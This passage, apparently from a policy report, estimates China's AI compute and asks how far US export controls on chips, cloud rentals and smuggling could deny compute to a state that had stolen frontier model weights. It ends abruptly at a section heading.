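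An older census of large machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave China 15 per cent of the compute and the United States about 75, but it sorted systems by location, not by user. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* starts from an American installed base about six times the compute available to Chinese firms. Such ratios count some chips on both sides, because a chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents is part of the American installed base and also available to a Chinese firm.

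These shares go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of chips for Google, more than all the AI compute inside China at the start of the year.

An estimate of C₀ for the end of 2026 therefore has to add later gains to the Chinese figure. The Lawfare analysis implies that Chinese factories would add about 450,000 H100e during 2026, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have reached the mainland. The amount smuggled is a guess, but if it was between 200,000 and 500,000 H100e, China would end the year with 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e inside its borders, before subtracting worn-out chips.

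### Licences, stockpiles and chips in service

It is easy to miscount the H200s China can use, because a licensed chip may not have reached a data centre. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to rely less on American technology, has not approved large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Only the 40,000 or so that have reached the mainland could be in service. Adding the three figures, for a total of 1.5 million, would surely count many chips more than once.

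The Hong Kong stockpile still belongs in the estimate, listed separately. It equals a third of everything ChinaTalk counted inside China, and Beijing's own policy keeps it idle. If Beijing had just acquired a leading model, it would have a new reason to change that policy.

Even a delivered chip may not be in use yet. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can then take weeks or months. At the rate the world's compute is growing, a three-month lag means about a quarter of all the compute sold is not yet running.

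Double counting is a particular danger with smuggled and rented chips. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese firms. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing, and Epoch AI lists these among the allegedly diverted chips at about 111,000 H100e. An analyst who counts all of Megaspeed's purchases as rented capacity and then adds the missing chips as smuggled has counted those 111,000 twice. (Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips.)

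Another common error is treating a count of chips as a count of H100e. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk recorded this as 140,000 H100e, but by Epoch AI's conversion the estimate is only 103,000 H100e, because some of the chips were older A100s.

### What a foreign government can still reach

For an official considering tighter controls, the location of the chips matters more than the total:

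| Compute | H100e | Reach of foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in mainland China, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | None over the chips themselves |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | Very little |
| Rented abroad, end of 2025 | 1.03 million | Considerable, though it varies by country |

Nobody can recall the chips already in mainland China. Export controls can slow the growth of that stock and make repairs harder, but China will keep using the chips until they fail. The H200s stored in Hong Kong are also on Chinese territory. BIS could revoke their licences, which would put pressure on Nvidia and on buyers who want to stay on good terms with it, but Beijing could move the chips to the mainland in days.

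Rented capacity is different because its owners can switch it off. It makes up about 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, and that is the most of China's existing compute that a new measure could remove at once. The amount is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets outer bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound assumes that Chinese firms rent a large part of all the compute American laboratories leave free, which is hard to believe.

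Even if a foreign government cut off all of this rented compute, China would still have 1.8 million H100e at home, nine times the 200,000 that a million copies of the hypothetical stolen model would need at 5 per cent utilisation. A state that stole weights would also hesitate to load them onto machines that an American company operates. But rented chips still help it indirectly, by taking ordinary work that would otherwise occupy chips in China.

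### What the state could gather for one project

China's compute belongs to many companies, most of it is spread over many sites, and much of it is serving customers who would notice if it stopped. A ministry can't draw on it as a single pool, so the relevant quantity for a stolen model's first months is how much compute the state could requisition within weeks.

ChinaTalk's demand figures put 128,000 H100e in training and 431,000 in serving users. If the training chips are busy for four months a year and the runs are staggered, about 85,000 are free at any time. Taking over a quarter of the chips that serve users would add 108,000, but it would slow chatbots and anger some companies. Some of these chips are abroad, and others would need new software before they could run the model. A fair guess is that Beijing could assemble 100,000 to 300,000 H100e in a few weeks, enough for between half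 a million and 1.5 million agents. Beijing already involves itself in companies' decisions about chips. AsiaOne cites a report that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and that Beijing wanted firms to use Chinese processors first for inference.

Scattered chips are good enough for inference, since one copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model fits on four servers. Training a successor is harder because it needs many well-connected chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. More than twenty Chinese organisations share the training chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, which total about a seventh of what OpenAI alone had for research at the end of 2025. To train a successor at anything like that scale, the state would have to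 stop most other model development in the country.

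## Cutting off rented compute abroad

Chinese companies were renting roughly a million H100e abroad when BIS began requiring licences for remote access on 19 November 2026. That rule is part of the baseline, C₀, and already targets most of the rented capacity. Further tightening could probably remove at most 150,000 to 550,000 H100e, depending on how many data centres stay under the rule's size limit, how many licences BIS grants and how many Chinese customers hide who they are.

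### Training abroad without importing a chip

Until November, an operator in Malaysia could buy Nvidia servers without a US licence and rent them out to a Chinese developer. The developer would send its code and training data over the network, run the job and download the finished weights. No chip entered China, so the rules on shipping chips did not apply. In January 2009, BIS concluded in writing that its regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

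Renting was illegal only in particular cases. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, lists three: when a company on the Entity List or a US sanctions list rented controlled compute without a licence, when a customer hid its real owner behind a shell company, and when someone sent the chips on to China.

Chinese firms' phrase for the usual arrangement translates as "train abroad, infer at home". Training needs the best chips, so developers do it overseas and keep the less demanding inference in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware that developers access through offshore partners. The delay on long-distance connections probably matters little for large-scale training on rented chips, because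 the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese firms could train this way because of that delay.

Few of the deals have a published size. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance's deal with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia covered about 36,000 B200s. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives chip counts for two smaller deals. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* describes another, which Moonshot dropped in the week BIS announced the rule.

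| Chinese customer | Data centre | Published size | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion | 37,500 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,800 |
| Moonshot (cancelled) | Indonesia | $150 million of access to Blackwell chips | 4,700, at Tencent's price per chip |

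Without Moonshot's, these deals come to about 133,000 H100e, or 13 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented total. Most of the rest is in clusters whose owners and tenants do not publish chip counts. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Caijing cites research showing that customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor at the end of 2023 and have since contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 2.3 gigawatts would power 1.6 million of them. But operators have not built all of this capacity, and much of it will serve customers who are not Chinese or do not use AI chips.

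Singapore matters more for billing than for hosting chips. About 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue goes through it, according to Caijing, but over 99 per cent of the equipment ends up elsewhere. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained its models in Thailand on a cluster of GB300s, which are newer Blackwell chips. Stanciuc reported that BIS's review of overseas rentals followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

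By Tan's count, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

### The licences required since November

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries. It added, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

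The main provision is an end-use licence requirement. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement just by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case. On paper, this is more lenient than its policy on sales, where its default is to refuse licences to sell Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

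An operator cannot escape the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The licence requirement also applies when an operator imports chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement either, because the rule has no minimum share of US content.

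Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security text, data centres that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That would be a serious threat to an operator planning to buy more Nvidia chips, but less so to one that has all the chips it needs. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved compute for five to seven years, according to Tan, so some operators may prefer to keep them and accept the restrictions.

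The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users of online shops and social media see. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption indirectly helps a state that steals model weights. ByteDance, for example, could move recommendation work to Malaysia and free chips in China for other uses.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the reporting conditions are met. These conditions require monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Oracle can still ship chips to Johor without this licence, but it needs the end-use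 licence if the chips will give ByteDance more than the permitted amount of compute. Japan, where Tencent made its deal, is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS says it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion or lower their status in the export control system.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The limit is easier to judge in hardware. At a TPP of 15,800 for each H100, it equals

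12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The 760 H100s would fill 95 servers of eight chips each and are equivalent to about 300 B200s. That is far too little compute to train a frontier model but plenty to run a stolen one on a small scale. At 5 per cent utilisation, they would run about 3,800 agents using the hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters. At the rate that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in the AISI's hardest hacking test, they could run nearly 140 attacks at once.

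TPP doesn't measure memory, so a customer can get more inference out of the allowance by renting H200s instead of H100s. Slower chips may not count towards the allowance, because the end-use licence covers the chips in BIS's advanced categories. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the H20 fell below the performance threshold BIS was using in early 2025.

It is also unclear whose compute an operator has to add up. BIS's text refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute for "companies" there. If each customer has its own allowance, one data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a licence. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to add up compute as key issues for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

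### Why estimates of rented capacity differ so much

Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the widest range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Its two ends measure different things, and the upper one is all the compute that was available to rent, for which customers from every country were competing. King started with the 20 million H100e that the main chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025. She removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left 16 million, and then the compute that American frontier laboratories use, which left 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers brought this down to 9 million.

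The lower figure counts known compute rentals by Chinese companies, most of them reported by journalists. It misses unreported deals, but King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.03 million at the end of 2025 also starts from known projects, then applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones that is largely guesswork.

The best-known forecast is from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP expected China's rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and its total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story. A Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), adds that IFP put the rented share at 24 per cent, which matches the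 figure for 2026 (0.24 × 4.6 million = 1.1 million).

IFP's figure for 2026 is almost the same as ChinaTalk's for a year earlier, although the world's AI compute roughly tripled in between. Either Chinese firms rented hardly any more compute in 2026, or one of the estimates is far off. If their rentals barely grew that year, a near-tripling in 2027 looks optimistic. IFP also projected the trend from before the November rule, so its 2.8 million is an estimate of what China would have rented without the rule and cannot serve as C₀ for the next measure.

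### Customers who stay hidden

Enforcement depends on cloud providers knowing their customers, and they already hold some of the necessary information. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that providers measure each customer's compute use for billing, and it proposes "know your customer" checks like those that banks carry out. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can also tell large-scale training from inference using non-confidential data, most of which they already have.

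Finding out who is behind a customer is harder. BIS expects operators to check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, but a shell company can hide its owners and a virtual private network can hide where its users are. A genuinely foreign company could also rent the chips and let a Chinese developer use them. The rule covers such indirect access, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the arrangement. Alternatively, a Chinese developer could move its headquarters and parent company to Singapore. It would then no longer count as Chinese under the rule's wording, although Chinese shareholders should still make an operator suspicious.

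Tan also warns that customers can spread a training run over several clusters to hide its size. Splitting work this way is awkward for training but easy for inference. A state could run 50,000 agents on 14 unconnected data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them. Running a million agents would take more than 260 data centres, and that many contracts would be difficult to keep secret.

BIS has few people to look for them. According to 정, it had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress provides the money. These officers also have to check physical shipments. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that BIS was stretched even before it took on oversight of cloud computing.

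Fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips may achieve more than inspections. Even before the rule, Nvidia had set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business, Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Some Chinese companies were then trying to reserve overseas capacity ahead of tighter controls, according to a Reuters story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). But a reservation made before 19 November gives them only the 90 days.

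Companies reacted strongly to the rule at first. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia compute to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. These accounts cover only the first two weeks, when companies tend to be most cautious because they don't yet know how BIS will apply the rule. Some of the business will probably return once BIS starts granting licences.

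Another source of uncertainty is the rule's position on the legality of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls that position "significant but contestable". If BIS's view prevails, operators may be liable for past deals and will want to drop their Chinese tenants quickly. Otherwise, BIS has less power over services that began before November.

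### What is left to deny

The estimate below shows how much of an initial 1 million rented H100e would remain available under the rule after the 90 days. The percentages are judgements, which an official with access to licence applications could improve.

| Route | Assumption | H100e that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute below the limit | 50 to 150 separate data centres with 700 H100e each | 35,000–105,000 |
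| Licences and recommender systems | 5 to 15 per cent of the total | 50,000–150,000 |
| Hidden customers and firms that move their headquarters | 5 to 20 per cent | 50,000–200,000 |
| Data centres in the United States | 2 to 10 per cent moves there | 20,000–100,000 |
| Total | | 155,000–555,000 |

If the four errors are independent, the total is more likely to be between 250,000 and 460,000. Using the wider range, the November rule itself would remove between 445,000 and 845,000 H100e.

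Including non-American chips would not raise the figures in the table. In practice they would come from Huawei or another Chinese company, and Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. If China did install some in Malaysia, it could have used them at home, so they belong in the count of domestic production.

The estimate depends heavily on the date. If rented compute would otherwise have reached 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2027 and the same percentages got through, 370,000 to 1.4 million H100e would remain available. The upper figure is unlikely, because operators would have to keep buying large numbers of new chips for customers they are hiding. Chips already in a data centre are easier to keep renting out quietly.

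Chips that China can no longer rent may also reach it through resale. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenants and needs to sell thousands of chips quickly may not vet the buyer carefully. US officials already suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on to China.

### Closing the remaining routes

BIS could do some of this alone. It could refuse licences by default instead of reviewing applications case by case, end the recommender exemption, or lower the limit. Lowering the limit to 76 H100s, a tenth of the present one, would remove nine-tenths of the compute in the table's first row if the number of data centres stayed the same.

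BIS has few powers over who uses chips in US data centres, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. This could become the largest gap, because US companies own most of the world's rentable compute. The Remote Access Security Act would close it by treating remote access as an export. It would also let BIS penalise a cloud provider for providing that access, whether or not the provider needs more chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill is not one of the three chip measures that senators have been trying to add to the defence bill, so the gap will remain even if those pass.

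Supporters of the act argue that it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip but allow its use over a network. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Tan objects that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, and that data centres abroad might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies would lose a source of information on Chinese developers, since US law lets them collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers.

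The intelligence objection is stronger after a theft, because the state would probably keep the stolen copy off American servers anyway. Cutting off its access to those servers would mostly affect its ordinary work, and Washington would lose a chance to see how the state's developers were progressing.

Tan reports another argument for restraint, that Washington could cut off cloud access quickly in an emergency, but only once. The November rule has already used most of that option. If officials discovered a theft now, they could still refuse every licence application and press operators to end existing contracts, but this would affect only the few hundred thousand H100e that remain. If all further steps together removed half of that compute, China would lose about 80,000 to 280,000 H100e, or 3 to 9 per cent of what it would otherwise have at home and abroad. At the growth rate in IFP's forecast,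 China would make that up in two to seven weeks.

Losing rented compute abroad would mainly affect training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. That is a severe setback for a company that has to develop its own models, but a state that had just stolen a model four to eight months ahead of anything it could download would already have made up much of the delay.

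## Stopping chip sales and smuggling

A chip inside China is more useful to a state that has stolen model weights than one rented abroad, because no foreign company can switch it off or see what it is running. Licensed sales to China have almost stopped, so banning them completely would remove little compute unless Beijing or Washington changed its policy. Smuggling brought in roughly 480,000 H100e in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and tougher enforcement might stop 40,000 to 300,000 H100e a year.

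### Licences for the H200

The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review of exports of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the exporter meets several conditions. Supplying China must not make American customers wait for the same chip or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own cloud customers. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, so Lawfare's figure of nearly 900,000 chips implies American purchases of about 1.8 million.

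Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, and the testing condition sends them through the United States, which collects a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff makes the chips more expensive, but none of the conditions would stop Beijing from using delivered chips to run a stolen model.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each may buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Ten full allowances would total a million chips, close to the 879,000 in the licence records. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips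 in August, and Grunewald puts the number on the mainland by November at about 40,000.

Beijing's limits are now tighter than Washington's. Beijing could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to a July report that AsiaOne cites. Most of each company's allowance has to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage there would need about 840 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each.

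The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is only about 96,000 chips at about $25,000 each, the price in several of Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stored chips as sales to another country, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 gave a number that was far too high.

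### What a full ban would remove

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. While the halt lasts, a ban on sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, would not deny China any additional compute.

If sales resumed, the effect of a ban would depend on how many chips Nvidia has already shipped and how many Beijing lets in. For past shipments, the table uses either 640,000 chips, which is the reported Hong Kong stock plus the 40,000 on the mainland, or 100,000, which is based on Nvidia's revenue. Each H200 counts as one H100e.

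| Without a ban | H100e removed if 640,000 have shipped | H100e removed if 100,000 have shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's halt continues | 0 | 0 |
| Sales resume and Beijing admits 200,000 in all | 0 | 100,000 |
| Sales resume and Beijing drops its limit | 260,000 | 800,000 |

In the middle row, a stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would more than fill Beijing's limit, so Chinese companies would not need new exports. The bottom row assumes that Nvidia would go on to ship everything the volume cap allows. This row is the most relevant after a theft, because Beijing would then have a strong reason to drop its limit. But a ban would not affect the chips already in Hong Kong.

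Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips without a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, and Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million in total, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). US rules exempt workstation chips with a TPP below 4,800, so each card provides at most 0.3 H100e. If Nvidia filled every order, China would gain up to about 1.8 million H100e.

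Nvidia cannot make nearly that many. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might receive 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, or 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that only about 1 per cent will arrive over the next few months, or under 20,000 H100e. Workstation cards generally have slower memory than data-centre chips, so these figures overstate their value for running a large stolen model. Still, a lower TPP limit for workstation chips would probably deny China more compute in 2027 than a ban on H200s, as long as Nvidia's halt continues.

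### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It has been part of the Senate's defence bill since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). If it became law around the end of 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, long after any model stolen now would have lost its lead.

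The bar would mainly protect against a change of policy. The orders for workstation cards, worth about $70 billion, give a rough idea of how much compute is at stake. Nanos and colleagues find that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade data average $350,000 to $450,000 each. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $70 billion would buy 1.4 million chips, or 3.5 million H100e, which is more than all the compute ChinaTalk counted for China at the end of 2025.

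Companies that expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to order more than they need, so perhaps half of this demand is real. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the US government would otherwise allow the sales, banning them would deny China about 175,000 H100e in expectation. Both the share of demand that is real and the chance of approval are guesses.

Faisal reports that the act would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. This provision could matter sooner than the ban, because the licences BIS has been granting are for H200s.

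### How smuggled chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks ordinary. In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them. The buyer may be a shell company, or a real data-centre operator that installs some of the chips and passes on the rest. The servers then travel through one or more other countries, sometimes with false labels or customs descriptions. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are named most often, although Nanos and colleagues believe that more chips are re-exported from the United States than from anywhere else.

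Chips that US rules restrict are easy to sell inside China because Chinese law does not forbid trading them. Chinese financing filings suggest that the owners can be ordinary companies. According to the filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Epoch AI's estimate

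In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval), with a median of 660,000. The study combined two estimates, one based on the chips that left legitimate trade and the other on the chips on sale in China.

The first method starts from twelve documented cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then makes three adjustments:

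1. It discounts individual cases. The study counts between half and all of the chips in the Supermicro case, for example, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.
2. It multiplies the total by about 80 per cent, because some reports and allegations will be wrong.
3. It divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent.

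A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on the last step. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest gives 191,000 H100e. Then

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The rough calculation would give 1.5 million if only 10 per cent of smuggling came to light, and 190,000 if 80 per cent did.

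The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The study assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumes each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked H20 sales. It then scales the result up to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

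The detection rate is the weakest part of the study. Epoch AI based it on tax evasion, where investigators find about 25 per cent of cases, and corporate fraud, where they find about 33 per cent, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is similar. The study gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the documented compute, and courts have not settled either case.

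The blended range is probably too narrow as well. Its lower end, 290,000, is above the lower ends of both methods (180,000 and 230,000) because the study averaged random draws from the two, so high and low errors cancel out. That is reasonable only if the errors are independent, but five of the twelve cases appear in the evidence for both methods. A lower end of about 200,000 would be safer.

The similar estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk don't add much support either, because Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS study and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

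### Trade records and electricity

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on how many smugglers get caught. Exporters outside China have good reason to hide shipments of restricted servers, but importers in China have little reason to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 study that looked for the resulting mismatch between import and export records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

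At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would amount to 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median for the same two years, a plausible share for one important route. This may be an overestimate, since some of the servers may have had no AI chips. But Nanos and colleagues explain that China records goods by where they were made, so the Malaysian gap may also miss servers made in Taiwan that only passed through Malaysia.

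Nanos and colleagues, of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, find a much larger mismatch for Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of this is legitimate trade through other countries, since Taiwan records only where goods go first, and it includes ordinary servers. But the servers China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had such high average prices that many must have contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. A $400,000 server with eight B200s works out at $20,000 per H100e, and at that price $11 billion would buy about 550,000 H100e.

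SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would power 1.1 million H100s. Blackwell chips do more work per watt, so if most of the chips were Blackwells, the total could be about 1.8 million H100e. Both estimates are well above Epoch AI's median, but they include most of 2026. Adding 550,000 to the 660,000 gives 1.2 million, so the two sources are closer than they seem. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the 1.5 gigawatts.

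### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

The known cases differ enormously in size:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000, worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 | US prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 missing in an audit, worth $1.7 billion | 111,000 | The US Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies smuggling |
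| Aperia | About 10,000, worth $250 million | 10,000 | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |

Of the four cases, only Hao Global has been resolved, and it is by far the smallest. Epoch AI also lists a case against Li Ming, involving about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, and one against ALX Solutions, involving about 1,600.

The Supermicro indictment says that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. For the rest, it says only that most of the servers the defendants directed to one Southeast Asian customer went on to China. The customer's lack of space is strong circumstantial evidence that they did. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

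The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Nvidia says it accounted for substantially all of the missing chips when it visited more warehouses, but it has not said how many chips it found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If no Megaspeed chips went to China, the rough version of Epoch AI's estimate would fall from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000.

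Other evidence points to a larger network. Grunewald cites a report in which two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That would be more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, although it is unclear how many of the 240,000 were Megaspeed's.

Nvidia's chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told senators, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would cooperate with investigators. He also announced a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

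### Checking where chips are

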